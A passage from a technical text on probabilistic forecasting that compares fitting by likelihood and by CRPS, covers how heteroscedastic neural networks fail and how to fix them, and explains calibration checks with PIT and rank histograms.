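| Bias-corrected ensemble (measured) | 1.66 | 1.89 |
| Its mean, with the right constant spread (calculated) | 1.52 | 1.66 |
| EMOS mean, with the right constant spread (calculated) | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| EMOS (measured) | 1.39 | 1.61 |

For pressure, about half the gain came from a better overall spread and half from a better mean, so letting the spread vary with the ensemble added almost nothing. For temperature, most of the gain came from widening the distributions. The remaining 0.03 could come from a changing spread or from errors that aren't exactly normal.

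EMOS+, a variant of the method, supports the same conclusion. Three of the runs started from closely related US analyses and were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 in one training window. This gave some runs negative weights, so the forecast pressure fell when one of those runs predicted higher pressure. EMOS+ sets negative weights to zero, removes those runs from the ensemble variance, and refits the model. The estimates of $d$ for pressure were then mostly above zero, so the near-duplicate runs had probably hidden a real link between spread and error. But the CRPS was 1.39 with both versions.

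### Maximum likelihood or minimum CRPS

Step 2 does not specify which score to use. Maximum likelihood, the classical choice, minimizes the logarithmic score on the training data. Gneiting and colleagues also tried minimizing the CRPS and compared the two methods on the test days.

| Variable and fitting method | Coverage of 66.7% intervals | Average width | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure, maximum likelihood | 68.1% | 4.92 | 1.394 |
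| Pressure, minimum CRPS | 65.9% | 4.71 | 1.393 |
| Temperature, maximum likelihood | 72.7% | 5.92 | 1.615 |
| Temperature, minimum CRPS | 68.6% | 5.43 | 1.606 |

For temperature, maximum likelihood gave intervals that were 9% wider than those from minimum CRPS and too wide for their stated probability. Even its logarithmic score on the test days was slightly worse, at 2.490 against 2.487.

The reason is how strongly an outlier affects each fit. Let $z = (y-\mu)/\sigma$ be the standardized error. The derivatives of the two scores with respect to $\sigma$ are

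$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LogS}}{\partial\sigma} = \frac{1 - z^2}{\sigma}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CRPS}}{\partial\sigma} = 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt\pi} .$$

If the derivative is positive, a smaller $\sigma$ would improve the score, and if it is negative, a larger $\sigma$ would. Under the logarithmic score, one outcome five standard deviations from the mean, which favours a larger $\sigma$, offsets 24 outcomes at the mean, which favour a smaller one. Under the CRPS, it offsets only 2.4 outcomes at the mean, because the derivative never goes below $-0.56$.

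This matters when the true errors have heavier tails than the normal distribution. Suppose they follow a Student's $t$ with 4 degrees of freedom and a scale of 1. A normal fitted by maximum likelihood then has a standard deviation of 1.41, and its nominal 66.7% intervals cover 76% of outcomes. Fitting by minimum CRPS gives a standard deviation of 1.18 and coverage of 68%. The temperature forecasts show a similar pattern.

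Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, reached the same conclusion from temperature forecasts at 11 places in central Europe. The two fitting methods disagreed when the forecasts used normal distributions, but gave nearly the same answer and better calibration with a Student's $t$. Both methods find the true parameters in large samples if the distribution family is right, so a clear disagreement between them is a sign that the family is wrong.

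When the assumed distribution family is correct, maximum likelihood is slightly more efficient, as their simulations confirmed. For a plain sample from one normal distribution, minimum CRPS needs about 5% more data to estimate the mean equally well and 24% more to estimate the standard deviation. Maximum likelihood is therefore the better choice for forecasters who trust their distribution family. For those who must use a normal distribution but suspect heavy tails, minimum CRPS is safer unless they care mainly about the far tails, which its smaller fitted spread understates further.

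### When the likelihood neglects the mean

EMOS has eight coefficients. A neural network that outputs a mean and a variance for each case may have millions of parameters, and the normal likelihood can then go wrong in two opposite ways. Both follow from its derivatives. For a single case, the loss and its derivatives are

$$\ell = \tfrac12\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2 - (y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4} .$$

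Training changes the network in the direction that lowers the loss. The derivative for the variance is zero when the variance equals the squared error, so the predicted variance settles near the typical squared error for similar cases. The derivative for the mean is the error divided by the variance, so cases with a large predicted variance have little influence on the mean.

Weighted least squares should give less weight to regions with high variance if that variance is real noise. But early in training, a region can have large errors because the network hasn't fitted it yet. The predicted variance then rises to match the errors, which reduces the region's weight and weakens the gradient that would improve the mean there.

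Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (heteroscedastic means that the spread varies). They trained a network on a sine curve of height 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01. With squared error, the network fitted the curve in about 100,000 updates. With the normal likelihood, it still missed part of the curve after 10 million updates and predicted a large variance there. The true curve is the best solution under both losses, so the failure comes from how training proceeds.

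Suppose the network already follows the curve in one region, with errors of about 0.01, but still predicts a flat line in another, with errors of about 0.28. If the predicted variance matches the squared errors in both regions, a case in the fitted region pulls on the mean with a strength of $0.01/0.01^2 = 100$, while a case in the other region pulls with a strength of only $0.28/0.28^2 \approx 3.6$.

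Seitzer and colleagues found the same problem in data from a simulated sliding object. The network fitted the easy cases very accurately but assigned a high variance to a group of hard ones, which were the most important because they recorded physical interactions.

### When the variance collapses

The opposite failure occurs when the network is flexible enough to pass through every training outcome. As the error approaches zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to the variance becomes $1/(2\sigma^2)$. This is always positive, so training keeps shrinking the variance, and faster as the variance gets smaller. Fitting a separate mean and standard deviation to each case fails in the same way.

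Suppose the true noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the network fits the training outcomes so closely that it predicts a standard deviation of 0.1. Its predicted mean includes the noise in the training outcome, so the error on a new outcome with the same predictors has a standard deviation of about 1.41. The nominal 90% interval covers 9% of new outcomes.

Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, found that many published training methods shrank the predicted variances almost to zero and gave extremely poor forecasts for new cases unless the variances were corrected on data kept out of training.

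### Remedies

Seitzer and colleagues multiply each case's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treat this factor as a constant when computing derivatives. The derivative with respect to the mean becomes $(\mu - y)/\sigma^{2-2\beta}$, so $\beta = 0$ gives the ordinary likelihood and $\beta = 1$ gives the mean the same updates as squared error. In the sine example, this changes each case's effect on the mean as follows.

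| $\beta$ | Pull of a well-fitted case | Pull of a badly fitted case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

They recommend starting with $\beta = 0.5$. On a simulated robot that picks up and places objects, this setting cut the root mean squared error by 41% compared with the ordinary likelihood and also improved the log-likelihood. The gain was smaller on 12 small standard data sets. There, $\beta = 0.5$ was best or statistically tied for best in mean accuracy on seven, compared with five for the ordinary likelihood and all 12 for plain squared error. The weighted loss is not a proper score, so they advise monitoring training with the ordinary likelihood.

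Another approach is to fit the mean first by squared error and the variance afterwards. A version by Stirn and colleagues, known as "faithful" training, fits both at once by minimizing the sum of a mean loss and a variance loss, but it stops the variance loss from changing the layers that the two outputs share. *CAAL* (2026) uses this method as a baseline for atmospheric data.

Protecting the mean in this way can make the estimated spread worse. Jordahn and colleagues give an example where one predictor determines the mean and another determines the spread. A network trained only to predict the mean can discard the second predictor, and no later step that relies on its final layer can recover the information. In their tests on QM9, a data set of molecular properties, faithful training sometimes gave a worse logarithmic score than assuming a constant variance.

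Their own method trains the mean in the usual way, freezes it, and then fits a simple variance formula on held-out data. The formula uses the network's intermediate layers, which still contain information that the last layer may have lost. For $U_0$, one of the energies in QM9, the logarithmic score (lower is better) was −3.46, compared with −2.93 for ordinary likelihood training and −2.85 for a constant variance. The method can't repair a poor mean. For the property $\alpha$, the mean-only network had an average absolute error of 0.077, against 0.044 for likelihood training, and its logarithmic score was also worse.

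Regularization, which penalizes mean or variance functions that vary too sharply, also prevents collapse. GAMLSS does this through its penalty on curves. Jordahn and colleagues say the necessary tuning is often impractical for large networks. The network can also output the mean divided by the variance, together with the negative inverse variance, which are then converted back to a mean and a variance. This makes training more stable, but *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) reports that it can reduce accuracy when the data contain no noise.

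The evidence is mixed on how serious the first failure is. Jordahn and colleagues mostly didn't see the mean being neglected in their experiments. Many existing methods did well when they were trained until the mean stopped improving and their variances were then corrected on held-out data. Using held-out data is therefore the remedy with the broadest support, and weighting is worth trying if the mean is clearly worse than under squared error.

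### Can fitting the spread improve the mean?

Cataldo added a scale output to three forecasting networks and tested them on electricity prices in five markets. The point forecasts improved in 28 of 30 comparisons, and both exceptions were for one of the networks, TimeXer, in the German market. Average squared error fell by 2.6% to 16.5%, depending on the network. Cataldo also ran a new search for the modified networks' settings, which could have favoured them, but TimeXer improved by about as much when it kept its original settings.

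Stirn and colleagues had earlier found worse point forecasts on four smaller networks, none of which were for time series. In the QM9 tests, likelihood training gave a much better mean for $\alpha$ and a slightly worse one for $U_0$.

Weighted least squares is a plausible explanation. Giving less weight to cases with high predicted variance makes the mean more precise if that variance reflects real noise, as with the 50 calm and 50 volatile outcomes, but if it reflects a poor fit, the weighting keeps the fit poor. Electricity prices have sharp spikes that are hard to predict, so the variance likely reflects real noise here, though Cataldo didn't test this. Cataldo also used the weighted loss with $\beta = 0.5$ for the normal versions, which limits the damage when the variance reflects a poor fit.

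### Uncertainty about the parameters

All these methods estimate the parameters. A plug-in forecast puts the estimates into the formula as if they were exact, which leaves out the possibility that they are wrong and makes the forecast distributions too narrow.

The simplest case is a sample of $n$ outcomes from one normal distribution. The sample mean has variance $\sigma^2/n$ around the true mean, so the difference between a new outcome and the sample mean has variance $\sigma^2(1 + 1/n)$. The sample standard deviation $s$ is also uncertain, and averaging over its possible errors changes the predictive distribution from a normal to a Student's $t$ with $n - 1$ degrees of freedom.

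| Sample size | Half-width of the plug-in 90% interval | Half-width with parameter uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.64$s$ | 1.92$s$ |
| 40 | 1.64$s$ | 1.71$s$ |
| 100 | 1.64$s$ | 1.67$s$ |

With 10 outcomes, the plug-in interval covers 85% of new outcomes instead of 90%. With 100, the difference hardly matters.

In a regression, the extra width also depends on the predictor's value. For a straight line fitted to 40 points, the variance of a new outcome around the fitted line is $\sigma^2(1 + 1/40)$ at the predictor's average. Three standard deviations from that average, it is $\sigma^2(1 + 1/40 + 9/40) = 1.25\sigma^2$, because an error in the slope moves the line more at greater distances. The forecast there should therefore be 12% wider than it would be from the noise alone, even if the noise is the same everywhere.

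A large data set can hide this problem when its cases are related. A 40-day EMOS window contains about 6,000 pressure observations, but nearby stations share the same weather, so the number of independent cases is much smaller. Gneiting and colleagues found that windows shorter than 30 days gave distributions that were too narrow, as expected when parameters are uncertain. Windows longer than 45 days gave gradually worse forecasts, presumably because the weather model's biases change with the seasons. They chose 40 days as a compromise.

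Forecasters can include parameter uncertainty by averaging over many plausible fits. Bayesian software draws thousands of parameter sets consistent with the data, computes the predictive distribution for each, and averages them. It takes less computation to refit the model on resampled data, or to train several networks from different starting points, and average their distributions. The average is wider than a typical individual distribution because the means differ, and has heavier tails because the variances differ.

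Some of the methods above account only for uncertainty about the variance. Seitzer and colleagues tested a Student's $t$ network on the robot task. It had a much better log-likelihood than the normal network with $\beta = 0.5$ (30.4 against 24.7), but its root mean squared error was 22% higher. Jordahn and colleagues fit a separate variance formula to each layer and average the resulting normal distributions, which have the same mean but different spreads. None of this averaging accounts for a wrong distribution family or a missing predictor, since every fit shares the same mistake.

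### The effect of the training score

Every strictly proper score favours the true distribution, but experiments in 2026 suggest that a forecaster's choice of training score still matters, and that the score the evaluator will use may not be the best one to train on.

Landsgesell and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) separate copies of RealTabPFN v2.5, a version of TabPFN, each with a different loss. The losses included energy scores with various values of $\beta$ (a different $\beta$ from the weighted likelihood's), squared error, and density-based scores. Another was the continuous ranked logarithmic score, which works like the CRPS but applies a logarithmic penalty at each threshold instead of a squared one. They evaluated every copy on every score.

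The copy trained on a given score was often not the best on that score. The one trained with the energy score at $\beta = 0.5$ was among the best at every value of $\beta$ tested, while copies trained at larger values were not consistently the best at the value used to train them. Fine-tuning on squared error reduced the root mean squared error by only about 1%, and improved the density-based scores less or made them worse.

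*ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026), a benchmark from the same team, shows how much this matters relative to the choice of model. It compares models on 101 data sets, with at most 2,400 training cases at a time. The table gives the average rank by CRPS in September 2026.

| Model | Average rank by CRPS |
|---|---|
| EXAONE Tabular | 8.7 |
| TabPFN v3 | 8.7 |
| RealTabPFN v2.5, tuned on the continuous ranked logarithmic score | 11.1 |
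| RealTabPFN v2.5, tuned on squared error | 14.8 |
| RealTabPFN v2.5, not fine-tuned | 18.2 |

Even fine-tuning on squared error, which ignores the forecast's spread, improved the CRPS ranking. But ranks exaggerate small differences, and by the benchmark's criteria the differences in the scores were negligible. Two newer models beat every fine-tuned version without being fine-tuned, so replacing the model helped more than changing the score used to fine-tune it.

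Landsgesell and colleagues did not isolate why a model can do best on a score it wasn't trained on. One possible reason is that maximum likelihood can estimate parameters more precisely than minimum CRPS, as it did for the standard deviation in the normal sample above. If the family is right, a forecaster judged on the CRPS can therefore expect to do better by training on the logarithmic score. In the EMOS temperature results, where the family had the wrong tails, minimum CRPS had the advantage instead. Landsgesell and colleagues therefore suggest treating the training score as a setting to tune. A forecaster would fit the model under a few scores and keep the version that does best on held-out data under the score that matters to the user.

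## Checking calibration with the probability integral transform

Fitting leaves the forecaster with a separate distribution for every case and only one outcome from each. The probability integral transform (PIT) makes these outcomes comparable by recording where each one falls within its own forecast. If $F_i$ is the predictive cumulative distribution function for case $i$ and $y_i$ is the outcome, the PIT value is

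$$u_i = F_i(y_i).$$

It takes one line of arithmetic per case. The binned forecast in the table is the demand forecast used earlier to explain bins.

| Forecast | Outcome | Calculation | PIT value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 30 | 130 | $\Phi\big((130-100)/30\big) = \Phi(1)$ | 0.84 |
| Waiting time, exponential with mean 10 minutes | 5 minutes | $1 - e^{-5/10}$ | 0.39 |
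| Demand, with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 for bins of width 50 starting at 0 | 120 | $0.1 + 0.4 + 0.3 \times 20/50$ | 0.62 |

A PIT value of 0.84 means that the forecaster gave an 84% chance to outcomes at or below the one that occurred.

### Why correct forecasts give uniform values

Suppose $Y$ really comes from $F$, and $F$ is continuous and strictly increasing. For any $u$ between 0 and 1,

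$$P(F(Y) \le u) = P(Y \le F^{-1}(u)) = F(F^{-1}(u)) = u .$$

If outcomes follow the forecast distributions, 10% of PIT values fall below 0.1, 50% fall below 0.5, and so on. The PIT values are then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and this holds for any continuous distribution. Gneiting and colleagues trace the transform back at least to the statistician Karl Pearson in 1933. Philip Dawid proposed it for checking forecasts in 1984.

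The proof covers a single outcome, but the outcomes in a series may come from distributions that differ and depend on the past. Diebold and colleagues prove that the PIT values are still independent and uniformly distributed if every one-step-ahead forecast is correct given the past.

To see why, fix everything that happened before step $t$. The outcome then has distribution $F_t$, so its PIT value is uniform. The same is true for every other possible past, so knowing the past does not change the probabilities for the next PIT value, which is what independence means. Their own proof uses densities. If $g_t$ is the true density at step $t$ and $f_t$ the forecast density, the joint density of the PIT values is a product of ratios,

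$$\prod_t \frac{g_t(y_t)}{f_t(y_t)}, \qquad y_t = F_t^{-1}(u_t),$$

and each ratio equals 1 when the forecasts are right.

The PIT lets an analyst pool cases whose outcomes have different distributions. In the calm-and-volatile example, an outcome of 1 in a calm case and an outcome of 3 in a volatile case both have a PIT value of 0.84 under the ideal forecast. PIT values for temperatures, waiting times and sales can go into the same histogram.

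PIT values also determine the coverage of every interval. An outcome falls inside the central 90% interval exactly when its PIT value is between 0.05 and 0.95. For a PIT value $u$, the smallest central interval that contains the outcome has level $|2u - 1|$, so an outcome with a PIT value of 0.84 is at the edge of the central 68% interval. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) replaces separate coverage tests at each level with a single test of whether the values of $|2u-1|$ are uniform.

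Checking interval coverage at only one level can be misleading. Gneiting and colleagues tested an autoregressive method with normal distributions on 5,136 two-hour-ahead wind speed forecasts for Stateline, a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. The method's 90% intervals covered 90.4% of outcomes, but its 50% intervals covered 55.6%.

### The procedure

1. Collect forecasts for cases that played no part in the fitting, and compute $u_i = F_i(y_i)$ for each.
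2. Draw a histogram of the values, with a line at the height expected under uniformity and a sampling band around it.
3. Read the shape of the histogram.
4. If the cases have a time order, plot the autocorrelations of the values and of their squared deviations from the mean.

Step 1 matters because a model has already adapted to the outcomes it was fitted on. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) notes that this pulls PIT values towards 1/2. For example, if a forecaster fits a regression with 20 coefficients to 40 outcomes, the errors on those outcomes have on average half the variance of the noise. The histogram would then have a hump in the middle even if the forecasts used the correct noise variance. A forecaster with too little data to set some aside can leave out one case at a time and forecast it from the rest.

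For step 2, Gneiting and colleagues find that 10 or 20 bins are usually adequate. If 1,000 forecasts are correct and independent, each of 20 bars has an expected count of 50 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} = 6.9$, so a 95% band runs from about 37 to 63. This band applies to each bar separately, so a perfect forecaster has one bar outside it on average, and all 20 stay inside about one time in three. A band that contains all 20 bars 95% of the time must extend about three standard deviations either side of 50, from 29 to 71. *PIT Histograms for Assessing Goodness of Fit of Probability Models* documents an R function that computes confidence limits for each bar.

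With fewer cases, it is better to plot the share of PIT values at or below each $u$ against $u$. This plot needs no bins, and its points should lie close to the diagonal if the forecasts are calibrated.

### Reading the shape

If the true distribution is $G$ and the forecaster issues $F$, the share of PIT values at or below $u$ is $G(F^{-1}(u))$. The density of the PIT values is therefore

$$\pi(u) = \frac{g(F^{-1}(u))}{f(F^{-1}(u))} .$$

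The histogram is high where outcomes occur more often than the forecast implies. In *Verification*, Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017) simulated 100,000 outcomes from $N(0,1)$ and drew histograms for four wrong forecasts. The formula gives the exact shares.

| Forecast | PIT below 0.05 | PIT from 0.45 to 0.55 | PIT above 0.95 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N(0, 1)$, correct | 5% | 10% | 5% | Flat |
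| $N(0.5, 1)$, too high | 12.6% | 8.8% | 1.6% | Slope |
| $N(0, 0.75^2)$, too narrow | 10.9% | 7.5% | 10.9% | U |
| $N(0, 2^2)$, too wide | 0.05% | 19.8% | 0.05% | Hump |
| Generalized extreme value, with a short left tail and a heavy right tail | 19.9% | 12.7% | 0% | Spike on the left, hump in the middle, nothing on the right |

When forecasts are too narrow, too many outcomes land in their tails, so the ends of the histogram rise. When forecasts are too high, outcomes tend to land in their lower part, so the histogram slopes down to the right, and it slopes up when they are too low.

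A U-shaped histogram can come from biased forecasts as well as from forecasts that are too narrow. Suppose the truth is $N(\mu, 1)$ and a forecaster issues $N(\mu + 1, 1)$ half the time and $N(\mu - 1, 1)$ the other half. Every forecast has the right spread, but 13% of PIT values fall in the lowest twentieth, 13% in the highest and only 6% in the middle tenth. Widening the forecasts would flatten the histogram without removing the bias. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (Hamill, 2001) warns against assuming that a U shape means the forecasts are too narrow.

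### Patterns over time

The autocorrelation at lag $k$ is the correlation between values $k$ steps apart. If the $n$ values are independent, it should stay within about $\pm 1.96/\sqrt n$ for most lags, which is about $\pm 0.03$ for 4,000 values.

Diebold and colleagues recommend plotting the autocorrelations of $u - \bar u$, where $\bar u$ is the average PIT value, and of its second, third and fourth powers. If the forecaster misses a trend or a slow swing in the level, high PIT values follow high ones, and this shows up in the plot for $u - \bar u$. Missed changes in volatility show up in the plot for the squares, because $(u - \bar u)^2$ is large whether a turbulent day produces a PIT value near 0 or near 1. They don't show up in the plot for $u - \bar u$, because a turbulent day can produce either as easily as the other.

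To demonstrate the procedure, they simulated 8,000 points from the GARCH model described earlier. They set $\omega = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.13$ and $\beta = 0.86$ to resemble asset returns, and the errors followed a Student's $t$ distribution with 6 degrees of freedom. The long-run variance is 1, and half of any rise in the variance remains after about 69 steps. Four forecasters then predicted points 4,001 to 8,000, and those who had to estimate anything used the first 4,000 points.

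| Forecaster | Histogram | Autocorrelation of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Always issues $N(0,1)$ | Clear peaks at both ends | Strong |
| Always issues the distribution of the first 4,000 outcomes | Almost perfectly flat | Strong |
| Fits a GARCH model with normal errors | Slight peaks at both ends and a hump in the middle | None visible |
| Fits a GARCH model with $t$ errors | Flat | None visible |

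The forecaster who always issues the pooled distribution assumes that the outcomes are iid. The overall distribution is right, so the histogram is almost perfect and the error shows up only in the autocorrelations. The normal GARCH forecaster gets the volatility pattern right but the tails wrong, and this error shows up only in the histogram, so an analyst needs both plots.

The autocorrelations help here only because volatile periods come in runs. If the calm and volatile cases of the earlier example arrive in random order, the pooled mixture forecaster's PIT values are exactly iid uniform, so neither plot can reveal a problem.

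### Formal tests

Analysts can also test the PIT values numerically. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) describes the binned check as a standard goodness-of-fit problem, testing whether the bar counts are consistent with equal probabilities. Pearson's test adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, also use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between $u$ and the share of values at or below $u$, and the Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to gaps near 0 and 1.

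Another group of tests starts by converting each PIT value to $z = \Phi^{-1}(u)$, which follows $N(0,1)$ if $u$ is uniform. For a normal forecast, $z$ is simply the error divided by the predicted standard deviation. Berkowitz's test, from 2001, fits the model

$$z_t = c + \rho z_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

and compares its likelihood with that of independent $N(0,1)$ values, for which $c$ and $\rho$ are 0 and $\varepsilon_t$ has variance 1. It checks the mean, the variance and the correlation between neighbouring values together. Mitchell and Hall (2005), in *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC*, point out that this version detects a wrong shape only through its effect on the mean and variance, so some analysts add a separate test of normality.

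Mitchell and Hall note that it is not known how dependence among the PIT values affects tests for uniformity, or how non-uniformity affects tests for dependence. Diebold and colleagues prefer plots to tests because a rejection alone doesn't show what to fix.

### Forecasts several steps ahead

A correct forecast made $h$ steps ahead still has a uniform PIT value, but neighbouring values are no longer independent. Suppose a quantity changes by an independent random amount each day. The error of a forecast made on Monday for Wednesday is the sum of Tuesday's and Wednesday's changes. The error of a forecast made on Tuesday for Thursday is the sum of Wednesday's and Thursday's changes. Both errors include Wednesday's change, so their correlation is 0.5. If the changes are normal, the PIT values have a correlation of 0.48, even though both forecasts are correct.

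For correct forecasts, this dependence stops after $h - 1$ steps. Diebold and colleagues therefore split the values into $h$ sub-series, each containing every $h$-th value, and test each at $1/h$ of the intended significance level. With 700 daily forecasts made seven days ahead, this gives seven sub-series of 100 values, each tested at 0.7%. The method wastes some information, which matters little for the very long series common in finance but a lot for a series of 700 days.

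### Counts and exact zeros

The proof that PIT values are uniform requires a continuous distribution. Suppose daily sales follow a Poisson distribution with mean 2. The cumulative probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 sales are then 0.135, 0.406 and 0.677. Even if the forecast is correct, the ordinary PIT value can never be below 0.135, and the histogram will have gaps and spikes.

One fix is to draw the PIT value uniformly at random between the cumulative probability just below the outcome and the cumulative probability at the outcome. A day with one sale then gets a random value between 0.135 and 0.406. If the forecast is right, one sale occurs on 27.1% of days, which equals the interval's length, so the PIT values are uniform again. The same method works for rainfall. If the forecast gives a 60% chance of a dry day and the day is dry, the PIT value is a random number between 0 and 0.6.

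Because of the randomness, the histogram changes a little with every run. In 2009, Czado, Gneiting and Held proposed a version without randomness that spreads each case evenly over its interval. With ten bins, a day with one sale adds 0.24 of a case to the second bin, 0.37 to the third, 0.37 to the fourth and 0.02 to the fifth. *Latent Gaussian Count Time Series* (2018) uses this histogram to check models of count series. *Changing contribution of a shared neighbourhood pattern* (2026) applies it to counts of reported violence against women and girls in the neighbourhoods of Medellín.

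### Rank histograms

When the forecast is an ensemble, the analyst can find the outcome's rank among the members instead of computing a PIT value. If the outcome and the $M$ members are exchangeable, each of the $M + 1$ possible ranks has probability $1/(M+1)$, so the histogram of ranks should be flat. Analysts break ties at random. Three groups of meteorologists independently proposed this rank histogram, also called the Talagrand diagram, in 1996 and 1997.

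The shapes mean the same as before. For example, the five-run ensemble for the Pacific Northwest was far too narrow, so its histogram would be U-shaped. Developers of machine-learning weather models use the same check. *GenCast* (2023) describes rank histograms pooled over grid cells and forecast dates. *IRENE* (2026), which covers a model that forecasts rain over Italy from radar images, computes a rank histogram for each lead time and summarizes it by its typical deviation from flatness.

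Treating the share of ensemble members below the outcome as an ordinary PIT value can create a false pattern in the histogram. With 20 members, this share can take 21 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. If the histogram has ten equal bins, nine contain two possible values and the last contains three, so a perfect ensemble puts 14% of cases in the last bin and 9.5% in each of the others. Choosing a number of bins that divides $M + 1$, where $M$ is the number of members, avoids this.

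Reusing one sample as the forecast for many outcomes causes a larger problem. Suppose a bank takes the last 250 daily returns as its forecast distribution for every future day. The true chance that a new return falls below the sample's 5% quantile varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. Every future day shares the same error, so collecting more outcomes doesn't remove it. *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform* (2026) raises the general problem of finite samples in connection with the European Central Bank, which recommends PIT-based checks of banks' internal risk models.

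A flat rank histogram also doesn't guarantee that the share of members predicting an event is a reliable probability. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) notes that small ensembles look overconfident on reliability diagrams even when their members are consistent with the truth. Suppose the true chance of rain varies evenly between 0 and 1 from day to day, and each of five members predicts rain with that chance. When all five predict rain, the ensemble's share is 100%, but it rains on only $6/7$, or about 86%, of those days. The members have the correct chance of rain, but five are too few to estimate it precisely.

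*Rank Histograms and Correlations* (2010) found that correlation over time and correlation between ensemble members both affect the histogram. It illustrated a method for filtering out these correlations, using temperature and wind speed forecasts for 90 US stations.

### Joint forecasts of several quantities

A forecast of a whole week, or of temperature and wind together, can be right about each quantity but wrong about how the quantities vary together. In the earlier example of weekly demand, a forecaster who treats perfectly correlated days as independent gets a flat PIT histogram for each day, but the 90% interval for the weekly total is too narrow and covers only 47% of outcomes.

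Diebold and colleagues extend the PIT to joint forecasts by splitting each one into a chain of conditional forecasts. The analyst transforms Monday's outcome with the forecast for Monday, Tuesday's with the forecast for Tuesday given Monday's outcome, and so on. If the joint forecast is right, all these values are independent and uniform. If outcomes on two days have a correlation of 0.8 and the forecaster assumes they are independent, each day's PIT values are still uniform, but the two series have a correlation of 0.79. The order of the days is arbitrary, and a week has 5,040 possible orders, each with its own set of PIT values.

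A joint forecast is often easier to check by reducing each outcome to one number, such as the weekly total, and comparing it with the same number computed from each simulated path. Statisticians call the function that computes this number a pre-rank function. *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization* (Laajil, Zhalieva and colleagues, 2026) lists pre-rank functions that measure the average of the quantities, their spread, or how much neighbouring ones differ. It adds one that projects the outcome onto the direction in which the forecast varies most, and this function detected errors in the correlations that the others missed.

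Each ranking function misses some errors. Averaging the ranks of the separate quantities lets a positive bias in one cancel a negative bias in another. Band depth ranking measures how central the outcome is among the simulated paths, but it can't distinguish a biased forecast from one that is too narrow. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen therefore recommend checking each quantity separately first, then using several functions.

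The shapes also need care. *Assessing the calibration of high-dimensional ensemble forecasts using rank histograms* (2013) found that too little correlation in the ensemble gives a U-shaped band depth histogram and too much gives a hump. (Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen attach these labels the other way round. In their formula the correlation between neighbouring points is $e^{-1/\tau}$, or 0.72 for the observations and 0.51 for the ensemble they describe as too strongly correlated, so the 2013 reading is the right one.)

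### Four forecasters with flat histograms

Gneiting and colleagues designed a simulation to show how much the PIT can miss. It starts from the weather thought experiment, where the ideal forecaster issues $N(\mu, 1)$ and the climatological forecaster always issues $N(0, 2)$, and adds two forecasters who see $\mu$ but distort it:

- The unfocused forecaster issues an equal mixture of $N(\mu, 1)$ and $N(\mu + \tau, 1)$, where $\tau$ is 1 or −1 at random.
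- Hamill's forecaster passes the task at random to one of three students, who issue $N(\mu + 0.5, 1)$, $N(\mu - 0.5, 1)$ and $N(\mu, 1.69)$.

Over 10,000 days, all four had nearly flat PIT histograms.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Width of 90% intervals | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
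| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

Coverage is also close to nominal for everyone, yet the climatological forecaster's CRPS is about 40% worse than the ideal forecaster's.

The histograms are flat because errors on different days cancel. For Hamill's forecaster, the student who forecasts too high has 12.6% of PIT values in the lowest twentieth, while the student who forecasts too low and the one whose forecasts are too wide each have 1.6%. The average across the three is 5.3%, compared with 5% for a calibrated forecaster. It would take about 24,000 cases for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

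The cancellation is exact for the unfocused forecaster. Let $A(x) = \tfrac12\big(\Phi(x) + \Phi(x-1)\big)$ be the forecast's cumulative distribution when $\mu = 0$ and $\tau = 1$, and let $x$ be its $p$-quantile. The outcome then falls below the forecast's $p$-quantile with probability $\Phi(x)$. When $\tau = -1$, the whole forecast moves down by 1, so the probability is $\Phi(x - 1)$. The average of the two is $A(x)$, which equals $p$ because $x$ is the $p$-quantile.

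Gneiting and colleagues call a sequence of forecasts probabilistically calibrated if this kind of average comes out right at every level:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T G_t\big(F_t^{-1}(p)\big) \to p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

where $G_t$ is the true distribution on day $t$. Under mild conditions this is the same as the pooled PIT values being uniform in the long run. The ideal, climatological and unfocused forecasters satisfy it, and Hamill's forecaster misses it by at most 0.0032 at any $p$.

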